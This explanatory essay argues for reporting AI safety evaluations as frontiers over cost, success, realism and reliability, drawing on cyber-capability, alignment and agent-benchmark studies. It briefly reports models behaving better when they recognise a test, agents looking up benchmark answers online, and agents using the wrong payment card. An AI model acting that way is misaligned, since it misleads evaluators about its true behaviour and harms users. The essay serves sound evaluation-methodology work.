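# Reporting AI safety evaluations on several measures instead of one headline number

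## What does a headline number leave out, and what is a frontier report?

An AI safety evaluation is a test of the harm an AI model could do. Developers and outside bodies, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research organisation METR, run these tests before a model's release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about a thousand runs for each model and at least one to two weeks of launching, restarting and checking them. But ministers, journalists and customers usually hear a single figure, the headline number. For example, they may hear that the model succeeded 70% of the time, that it passed, or that it can finish tasks that take a person four hours.

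The proposed alternative is a frontier report, which gives several results and the conditions under which testers got each one. A reader can then see, for example, how much more often a model succeeds when someone spends more on it. "Frontier" here means a line on a graph, explained below, and is unrelated to the term "frontier model", which means one of the most advanced models.

In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described how OpenAI's newest models performed against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's (2026) news article, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the result in its title, and its summary line adds that the model solved the network in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. AISI's abstract warns that, because the safeguards were off, the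 results do not reflect what the models do in public deployment. The 12-out-of-12 figure is accurate and alarming, but readers can't tell from it what a run cost, whether a tenth of the money would have been enough, how closely the network resembled a real company's, or what an ordinary customer could achieve with the safeguards on.

### Three kinds of evaluation

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation that testers still keep separate. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model *can* do something that could cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack. An alignment evaluation tests whether it *tends* to behave in ways its developers did not intend, such as deceiving its user or resisting shutdown. The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says the first kind pushes the model to its limits to set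 an upper bound, while the second shows what the model does by default.

Safeguard evaluations measure how well a model's protections against misuse hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, contrasts them with tests of maximal capability in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Testers run the capability tests before the protections are added, using every available tool, including further training of the model. They run the safeguard tests afterwards, mostly by varying the prompts. Even for maximal capability, the Forum wants testers to assume a particular attacker, such as someone who has stolen the model but has little computing power to retrain it, rather than one with unlimited resources. Both kinds of test therefore involve assumptions about the attacker's means, but headline numbers seldom include them.

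The usual headline number for a dangerous-capability evaluation is a success rate or a time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on each task, fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance falls to 50%, or to 80%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, though people often read it that way. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon also depends on the budget, meaning the tokens (fragments of text),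 money or time that a model or tester may spend on an attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports one model whose horizon on hacking tasks rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the budget was twenty times larger.

For an alignment evaluation, the headline number is typically the share of test conversations in which the model misbehaved, or a second model's rating of how concerning the behaviour was. For a safeguard evaluation, it is the share of attacks that succeeded, or of harmful requests the model refused. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 of them (79%) use a pass-or-fail share as their main or only measure.

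A single figure can also unintentionally mix two kinds of evaluation, one of capability and one of safeguards. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a set of hacking challenges on several models. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. Kassianik and colleagues point out that this score is not evidence of low capability. It isn't a proper safeguard result either, since nobody was trying to persuade the model to comply.

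Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a capability or behaviour through better prompts, better tools, more attempts or a better scaffold (the software that lets a model act in steps). A low score after weak elicitation could mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to draw out what it can do. METR tries each new model on a small practice set first, to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) deliberately used only simple methods, so they present their results as a lower bound on what such methods can draw out.

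### Cost, success, realism and transferability

Testers who report a cost should state whose cost it is. For risk, the relevant cost is the attacker's, measured in the tokens, dollars or hours that one attempt takes. Dollar figures depend on what the tester counts. Kassianik and colleagues count the model's tokens and paid lookups in outside databases, but leave out computing infrastructure and human reviewers' time. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) separates the fixed cost of tuning an agent once from the variable cost of each run. That distinction could matter a good deal for an attacker, because an attack that took months to develop may be very cheap to repeat.

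Testers have their own costs in staff, computing and weeks of work. AISI says that a test underestimates the model if its budget is too low, but that the institute pays for tokens that add nothing if the budget is too high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that more realistic evaluations are often slow and expensive, especially when they need many qualified participants. From here on, "cost" means the cost of the attempt unless the text specifies the tester's cost.

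Success is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal, and whose goal that is depends on the test. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the model succeeds by completing the harmful task. In a safeguard evaluation, the attacker succeeds by getting past the protections, so a higher rate is worse for the developer. The word "success" fits alignment evaluations less well, because the tester records how often, or how badly, the model misbehaves. Reports should also give the number of attempts allowed, because it affects the percentage. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how software functions without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

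Realism is how closely a test resembles the real use or attack it stands for. It matters most in alignment testing because of evaluation awareness: a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The simplest measure is how often a model mentions that the situation looks like a test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) therefore uses the realism win rate. A language model acting as a judge reads one transcript from a test and one from real deployment, then picks which is the test. The win rate is the share of pairs the judge gets wrong. A judge that could not tell them apart would be wrong half the time, so 50% is about the best result a test can achieve.

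Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat spoken suspicion as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and the ability to sort transcripts when asked as probably nearer an upper bound. The win rate depends heavily on which real transcripts go into the comparison. Kissane and colleagues found that their judge tended to mistake real but harmful conversations for tests. To address this, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes ten sessions with misbehaviour among its 30 real ones, so that bad behaviour alone does not mark a transcript as a test.

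Transferability is how well a result holds for other models, tasks or settings, above all real deployment. It has no agreed unit. Evaluators could report the gap between a model's test score and its score elsewhere, or how well the ranking of models in one setting predicts the ranking in another. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the gap exists because safety tests measure proxies. For example, a model that can recite a laboratory protocol may give a malicious user nothing that a web search would not. Transferability is different from realism, and a test can have one without the other. A lifelike coding session may reveal very little about how the same model would handle a hospital's records. METR, whose tasks are mostly software work, expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

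### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Suppose a tester sets one model to break into a simulated company network and tries four setups. The figures are invented.

| Setup | Cost per attempt | Success | Realism win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short run, basic tools | $10 | 20% | 8% |
| B: longer run, better tools | $50 | 45% | 10% |
| C: longer run, network copied from a real firm | $60 | 40% | 30% |
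| D: very long run, many parallel tries | $400 | 70% | 6% |

If we ignore the last column for now, B dominates C because C costs more and succeeds less often. One result dominates another if it matches or beats it on every measure and beats it on at least one. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the condition in symbols: a dominates b when z_m(a) ≥ z_m(b) for every m and z_m(a) > z_m(b) for at least one m, where z_m(a) is the score of option a on measure m. For cost, the sign is reversed because less is better. The Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of results that no other result dominates. On cost and success, it consists of A, B and D.

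"The model breaks in 20% of the time" and "the model breaks in 70% of the time" are both true headlines here, for the same model. Kassianik and colleagues found a smaller gap in real results. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of their hacking challenges under a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% under a cap of $2.10.

With the realism column back, B no longer dominates C, because C is the more realistic test, so all four setups are on the frontier. Adding a measure usually has this effect, because results on the frontier stay there (unless they were tied with another on every earlier measure) and results that had dropped out can come back. The frontier also keeps some useless points. A setup that spends nothing and never succeeds is undominated, because no setup can spend less. *On-Policy Self-Evolution*, which picks among repairs to an agent's behaviour, has the same problem with repairs that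 refuse everything, so it sets minimum scores to exclude them before computing the frontier.

Realism indicates how far to believe the tester's results, unlike cost and success, which describe what an attacker could get. No attacker would choose C over B, but a reader might well give C's 40% more weight than B's 45% because C's result came from a setting closer to a real firm.

### Whose frontier?

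Most people who have seen a Pareto frontier in AI have seen one where each point is a different model or agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) uses such a frontier to identify "the models with the best accuracy at a given budget", which helps a customer decide what to buy. The leaderboard also joins its points with straight lines, because a user can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another and get an average cost and accuracy between the two. This works for averages over many tasks, but not for an attacker with one target and $100, who cannot buy a quarter of setup D.

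The frontier in the invented example shows cost and success across test setups for one model. This helps in assessing risk because it shows what someone with a given budget could get out of the model. McFadyen and colleagues note that both ends matter, because the expensive end shows what well-resourced actors could do and the cheap end shows how accessible the capability is to everyone else.

Testers can also draw a frontier across designs of the test itself. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared two ways to use extra computing power in automated alignment tests. Rewriting each step to look more like deployment made the tests more realistic, while running the test much longer and keeping the worst stretch turned up more concerning behaviour. Neither design dominated the other. The tester chooses among the options on this frontier, and a better option benefits everyone who relies on the test.

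In a hazard test the reading is reversed, because the frontier across setups traces the worst case found so far. Suppose someone discovers a setup E that breaks in 70% of the time for $40. E dominates B, C and D on cost and success. On a shopping chart this would be good news, but here it means that an attack that used to cost $400 now costs $40. Yu and colleagues make the same point about whole models, noting that GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on any test of skill but may still rank below it on safety, because GPT-2 is not capable of helping to design a weapon.

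A frontier report should describe its frontier as the one "found so far". *MOAE* (2026), which searches for agent designs that do well on several measures at once, warns against treating its surviving candidates as an approximation of the true frontier. It also warns against reading an attack success rate of zero as proof of safety, since it means only that none of the attacks tried succeeded. In a hazard test, untested setups can move the frontier only towards more danger.

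### Curves, profiles and frontiers

A curve shows how one measure changes as the tester varies one setting. AISI calls a plot of success against computing budget a capability curve, and notes that if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound. Some curves already contain a frontier. For example, if a task counts as solved at the budget where the model first solved it and at every larger budget, then raising the budget can never lower the score, and every point where the curve steps up is undominated on budget and success.

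A profile is a row of separate scores with no trade-off between them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gives one for attacks on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15%, 17% and none. If the four levels are treated as four measures, Astra dominates Sol, so the frontier across these two models is a single point. Publishing only the frontier would leave out the interesting part, which is Sol's scores and the improvement they show. Many dangerous-capability results are not even profiles. *FUSE* (2026) criticizes much earlier work for covering one capability at a time or reporting independent measurements that nobody can combine.

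A frontier report gives the curve or the Pareto frontier across several measures, with the conditions of each point, because a point without its conditions is only a headline number. For setup D, those conditions would include the $400, the number of parallel tries, the tools, and whether the safeguards were on.

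## What happened when machine-learning benchmarks reported cost beside accuracy?

Researchers who compare AI models for ordinary work, such as programming or customer service, moved away from single scores before safety testers did. In 2022 a group at Stanford released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which scored language models on measures such as robustness, fairness and efficiency as well as accuracy. This gave each model a profile, but readers still had to work out the trade-offs between measures themselves. HELM also tested models that answer prompts, rather than agents, which act in many steps. Agents can cost very different amounts to run on the same task, and by 2024 those costs had become hard to ignore.

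### Accuracy for sale

The Princeton paper *AI Agents That Matter* argued for reporting cost. A language model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a developer who has a way to check them can keep asking until one passes. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, went from near 0% accuracy on a single try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million, using the same model throughout. It got credit if any of its top ten answers was right. Developers can therefore climb a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone by paying for more retries, and according to the paper there is no obvious limit to this.

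The Princeton group then re-ran three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. All three agents run the code that a model has written and, if it fails the example tests, respond with a technique such as debugging the code or prompting the model to reflect on its mistake. The group compared them with some deliberately simple strategies. "Retry" asks the same model again, up to five times. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls how much the answers vary. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

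Warming was about as accurate as the best published agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than one version of LDB at less than half the cost. The papers that introduced these agents had not reported cost as a main result, and the Princeton group knew of none that had compared its agent with baselines like these. So researchers had credited planning, reflection and debugging with gains that repeated attempts alone might have produced. HumanEval is fairly easy, though, and *AI Agents That Matter* acknowledges that the elaborate methods may be worth their cost on harder problems.

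Once the group reported cost beside accuracy, they could design for both. On HotPotQA, a test whose questions each require several documents to answer, they searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. This cut the cost of each run by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 questions.

### Why a mixture can beat an agent

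The frontier in *AI Agents That Matter* is stricter than a plain Pareto frontier, because it also counts mixtures of agents. Suppose agent A costs $1 per task and solves 40% of tasks, while agent B costs $5 and solves 80%. (The figures are invented.) For each task, a user picks at random, choosing A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Over many tasks the averages are:

cost = p × $1 + (1 − p) × $5

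success = p × 40% + (1 − p) × 80%

With p at one half, the user pays $3 and solves 60% on average. As p goes from 0 to 1, the averages trace the straight line between B and A, so the user can reach any point on that line by choosing p.

A third agent, C, costs $3 and solves 55%. Neither A nor B dominates C, since A solves less and B costs more. But an even mixture of A and B costs the same as C and solves more, so C is left off the line. On HumanEval, a single attempt by GPT-4 was left off for the same reason. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also includes the option of using no agent, which costs nothing and solves nothing, so the line starts at zero.

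### Expensive runs that bought nothing

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, led by two of the same researchers, applied the method on a much larger scale. The team tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of the benchmarks, and on average less than a third of the models were on it.

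Claude Opus 4.1 then cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. Opus 4.1 was on the cost-accuracy frontier in one of eight benchmarks. The team didn't run it on the ninth because they expected that to cost about $20,000. When the team raised the reasoning effort, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

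However, a model can be on the frontier because it is cheap, without being especially accurate. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven of the nine benchmarks, more than any other model. It had few rivals at its price of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, and the frontier always includes some model at the cheap end. A buyer with a hard task might still be right to choose another model.

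Paying more sometimes does improve accuracy. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems drawn from scientific research. The best agent scored 53.0%, while a simple agent running GPT-5-mini scored 32% at $0.04 per problem, less than a tenth of what the best performers cost. Whether the extra 21 percentage points are worth the higher cost depends on the buyer.

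### Which cost?

Which models are on the frontier depends on whether cost is measured in tokens or dollars. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars in only one, because its tokens were expensive. Prices also change quickly, and the price of OpenAI's o3 had dropped by 80% since its release.

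A model with low token prices can still be expensive to use. Bragg and colleagues found that two weaker models, with token prices 3 to 25 times lower than those of stronger ones, often took more steps or got stuck in loops. Agents built on the weaker models cost twice as much and scored lower. Testers therefore have to measure the cost of whole runs.

To keep comparisons fair when prices change, Bragg and colleagues calculate every agent's cost from one frozen price list, and recalculate every cost if they update the list. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends publishing token counts alongside dollars so that anyone can apply current prices. Token counts seem more useful for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because readers need to know what an attack would cost now, and the price on the day of the test may tell them little about that.

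The choice of cost unit can also make a product look cheaper than it is. The developer Mistral advertised a model with a chart that used active parameters, the part of the network that processes each token, as a stand-in for cost. On that chart, an older Mistral model looked about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for the Mistral model.

A benchmark can report dollar costs accurately and still misrepresent the cost of real use. NovelQA asks all its questions about a novel at once, so the cost of having a model read the whole book is counted only once. Real users ask one question at a time. The Princeton group compared reading the whole book with retrieval, which fetches only the relevant passages, and found the two about equally accurate. Retrieval was more than 20 times cheaper in realistic use but only twice as cheap on NovelQA. Realism therefore matters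 as much for the cost measure as for the task. A hacking test that counts the cost of only one clean attempt could be just as far from the cost of a real campaign.

### When more effort costs less

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle-like tests of general reasoning, displays scores against cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* joins up the results of one model at different levels of reasoning effort, and its notes describe the typical shape as a curve that flattens out as the model thinks for longer. The results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 looked nothing like that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the run at six levels of effort in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter setup uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps. (The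 table rounds costs to the nearest $100.)

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapter setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapter setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
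| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the standard setup, maximum effort was both the most accurate and the cheapest of the six effort levels, presumably because a model that works out a game early needs fewer turns to finish it. Of all twelve runs, only the adapter runs at maximum and high effort are on the frontier. The choice of setup made far more difference than the effort level, which is a strong reason to publish the conditions of each point. ARC Prize now reports both setups, using the standard one to compare companies on equal terms and the adapter to see what a model can do with its own developer's tools.

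These frontiers go out of date quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on an earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score a year later was 91.25%. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter.

### A frontier that users may never reach

A mixture picks agents at random. Someone who knew which model was best for each question could do much better, and Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tried to measure how much. They ran 21 models ten times each on the questions in 16 benchmarks. They then imagined an oracle, a selector that knows each model's chance of answering each question correctly. For every question it gives each model a value:

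value = α × quality − (1 − α) × cost

Both quality and cost are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each question, the oracle picks the model with the highest value, and the average over all questions gives one point on the chart. The weight α runs from 0, where only cost counts, to 1, where only quality counts. Varying α over this range traces the frontier.

The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4% accuracy, and the oracle reached 88.8%. The oracle could also match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. Fowler and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as a 54% cut in errors, but that figure is an average of 16 percentages, and benchmarks with very few errors left raise it. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of 36%.

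Picking winners after the fact also flatters them. Suppose two models each have an even chance on some question, and one of them happens to get it right in seven tries out of ten. A naive oracle picks that model and records 70%. For equally good models, Fowler and colleagues put the overestimate at roughly

σ × √(2 ln L / G)

where L is the number of models, G the number of tries and σ the standard deviation of a single result. With 21 models and ten tries, that comes to about 0.78σ. They correct for it by estimating what the oracle would score with unlimited tries. The correction is usually small, but on BigCodeBench, a programming test, it lowered the oracle's score from 53.6% to 49.1%. Safety testers face the same trap if they try twenty setups a few times each and report the best one. They should re-run the winner before they quote its score.

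According to the paper's title, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. This figure comes from having all 21 models answer each question ten times, with a free and infallible judge picking a correct answer if there is one among the 210. The abstract describes this as a comparison at matched cost, but the paper's tables put the average cost at $9.34, about 55 times the $0.17 for the top single model. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a perfect judge is unrealistic, and they expect that asking the models one after another, and stopping at a right answer, would be cheaper.

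Even the more modest frontier may be unachievable, because the oracle chooses models using the answer key, while a real user has to guess from a question's wording which model will do best. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that sells software for making that guess, so they have an interest in the gap looking large. Their curve is better read as an upper limit on what choosing between these models could achieve.

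### Reliability as a further measure

Cost and average accuracy still don't show whether a model will succeed every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five averaged 86%, and the best scored 92.4%.

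Kelly and colleagues started only with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so their figures are not failure rates for easy questions in general. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently is more informative, and for the weakest models it was 80 percentage points.

The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps in a task. Bragg and colleagues point out that an agent with a 70% chance of completing each of ten steps in an experiment has about a 3% chance of completing them all (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). The best agent in their tests completed every step 5% of the time.

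Readers also can't infer reliability from accuracy or cost. Fowler and colleagues scored reliability on a scale where 100% means that a model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, and 0% means that every question is a coin toss. The models they tested scored between 76.3% and 90.2%, and these scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy or cost. For safety, how much reliability matters depends on who is relying on the model. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, while a company that uses a model to block dangerous requests needs it to work every time.

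### Did anyone behave differently?

The people who run benchmarks slowly began to report cost beside accuracy. Bragg and colleagues compared their suite with ten others in August 2025 and found that only three of the ten took account of cost. The three included *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* but not Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that AISI helped to produce. Government testers have since begun to vary the budget and publish the results.

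By November 2026, a place on the Pareto frontier had become headline news. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added in its full title that OpenAI's new models held "most of the Cost per Task Pareto frontier". The title still put the models' rank in a combined index first, and that rank is a headline number of the older sort. The models on the frontier again depended on the unit. OpenAI shared the cost frontier with Anthropic and Meta, and the output-token frontier with a single Anthropic model.

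There is less evidence about buyers, since none of these projects tracked what people chose after seeing the charts. The way people shared GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is not encouraging. ARC Prize had published the cost and setup of every run, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the figure that spread was 99.9% against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different setups. Publishing the full table let critics correct the comparison but didn't stop people from making it.

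### Where shopping and safety part ways

Safety testers still need to consider dominated models, even though buyers can ignore them. People keep using these models, and a harmful model is still harmful even if another does the same harm more efficiently. For example, anyone can download DeepSeek R1, which was on none of the nine frontiers in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

Product benchmarks also tend to treat all failures alike. An agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks the user's credit card details both score zero. When the leaderboard's team had a language model search the logs, they found agents booking flights with the wrong card. They also found false successes, including eight cases on one benchmark where an agent had looked up the answer online. A cost-accuracy chart shows neither problem, but in a safety test the agent's actions during the task may be the main result.

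Failed attempts also have different consequences for attackers. A buyer pays for some extra tokens, but someone breaking into a company's network may set off an alarm, which a chart in dollars leaves out. On the other hand, attackers sometimes have the free and perfect judge that Fowler and colleagues could only assume. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, whereas a patient can't tell which of 210 answers to a medical question is right. If nobody is watching the network, the hacker may get much closer to the oracle's frontier than an honest user could.

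A hazard report that gives the cost of an attack can understate the danger once prices fall. Artificial Analysis found that, within a few months of GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol matched it on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15% of the cost per task. If hacking ability became cheaper at the same rate, an attack that cost $400 when tested would cost about $60 a few months later.

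## How much does a capability score depend on the budget?

The budget that testers allow can change whether a model succeeds. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI published measurements of this effect in mathematics, software, medicine, general knowledge and hacking.

### The experiment

The main experiment tested six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each attempted tasks from five benchmarks in the same simple scaffold. The team then added results that AISI had already collected on two hacking benchmarks, bringing the total to twelve models. One, Cyber CTFs, consists of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

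| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in this study (tokens) | Average gain from usual budget to cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 points |
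| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medicine | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points |
| Cyber CTFs | Hacking puzzles | 71 | – | 50M | not calculated |
| The Last Ones | Network attack | 1 | – | 100M | not calculated |

A model can't fit 10 million tokens in its context window, so whenever the record grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced older parts of it with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if a second model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

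In the main experiment, each model ran ten times on every task. In five runs, it received only an acknowledgement after each submission. In the other five, it received feedback on whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had scored), and a fully correct answer ended the run. The hacking results come from five runs per task, all with feedback on whether the model had succeeded.

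### From five runs to a curve

For each run i, let sᵢ be its final score, which on most of these benchmarks is 1 if any submission was right and 0 if none was. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The run's curve is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where the indicator 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if the run had reached its final score by t tokens, and 0 otherwise. The curve for a set of N runs is the average:

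S(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

Suppose a model makes five runs at one task, each capped at 10M tokens. Three runs succeed, after 0.4M, 2M and 9M tokens, and the other two fail. Only one of the five runs has succeeded by 1M tokens, so S(1M) = 20%. Likewise, S(5M) = 40% and S(10M) = 60%. Any of these could have been the headline number. The tester gets all of them from the same runs, so the whole curve takes no more compute than the 10M score alone.

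S(t) can never fall because a run keeps its best score, but a model's actual performance can get worse as the budget grows. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a 2026 survey, notes that a larger budget need not improve results for every method, and a model that submits the right answer may later replace it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission instead of their best, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. They dropped most on HealthBench and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it.

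The low-budget end of the curve has a different weakness, because the tester gets those scores by taking long runs and cutting them off afterward. METR points out in a July 2026 catalogue of ways to measure capability that someone who expects to work for a day will plan differently from someone who expects to work for a week. The 20% at 1M tokens shows how far the long runs had got by then, and a model that knew it had only 1M tokens might do better.

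### Where more tokens helped

Scores rose most on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, by an average of nearly 12 percentage points on each. But the gains varied a good deal between models, and the margins McFadyen and colleagues give for the two averages (±11.0 and ±10.4 points) are almost as large as the averages themselves. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so each task is worth about 8 points.

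On Cyber CTFs all ten models were still improving at the 50M cap. The test for "still improving" compares the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth at the cap = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

This gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the team counts a gain of at least 1 point as growth. That is a low threshold, but other results suggest the late gains in hacking are substantial. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10M to 50M tokens. Each run cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60, so five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550 per model.

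On The Last Ones, two of the five models levelled off before the 100M-token cap. The older one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably did so because it got stuck early, and Claude Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps. AISI reports that no model finished the whole attack on fewer than 30M tokens.

A larger budget helps with software, but most of the gain comes before the point where McFadyen's comparison starts. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose only 0.3 points in that comparison, but testers already allow up to 16M tokens on it, so the new cap less than doubled the budget. Starting from 1M tokens, AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10M.

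HealthBench scores barely changed even though the cap was more than 600 times the usual budget, but almost no run came near that cap. Every HealthBench run without feedback ended because the model kept repeating itself. The experiment shows that models in this scaffold ran out of new answers early, but it is weak evidence of how they would score if they used 10M tokens productively. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, and an agent can't check medical advice this way.

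Published scores seldom come with enough information to place them on a curve of score against budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including developers' own announcements, and found that 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the researcher Noam Brown proposes that developers' safety thresholds should account for performance at high budgets.

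Knowing when to stop a test is also getting harder. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when given more computing power than they used on any task in training. If so, testers can't safely treat that training maximum as an upper limit. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test by checking whether extra tokens still let the model solve harder tasks. It is also trying to forecast results at large budgets from runs at small ones.

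### Reach, reliability and efficiency

When a newer model has a higher curve, it may be solving tasks that older models never could, solving the same tasks more often, or solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these possibilities:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes a single lucky success.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach.
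- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

For each benchmark, a regression uses a model's release date and the task's difficulty to predict the chance that the task is within the model's reach, the model's reliability, and the number of tokens it uses per solution. The models tested on Cyber CTFs run from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to Mythos Preview, released a year later. For a task of average difficulty, the estimated chance that it was within reach rose by 49 percentage points over that year, reliability rose by 22 points, and tokens per solution fell by about three quarters.

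Only hacking improved so much on reach, reliability and token use. Reach increased on all six benchmarks in this analysis (The Last Ones, a single task, was left out), and reliability increased on all but HealthBench. Newer models used about a third fewer tokens on TerminalBench and a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, but token use didn't clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

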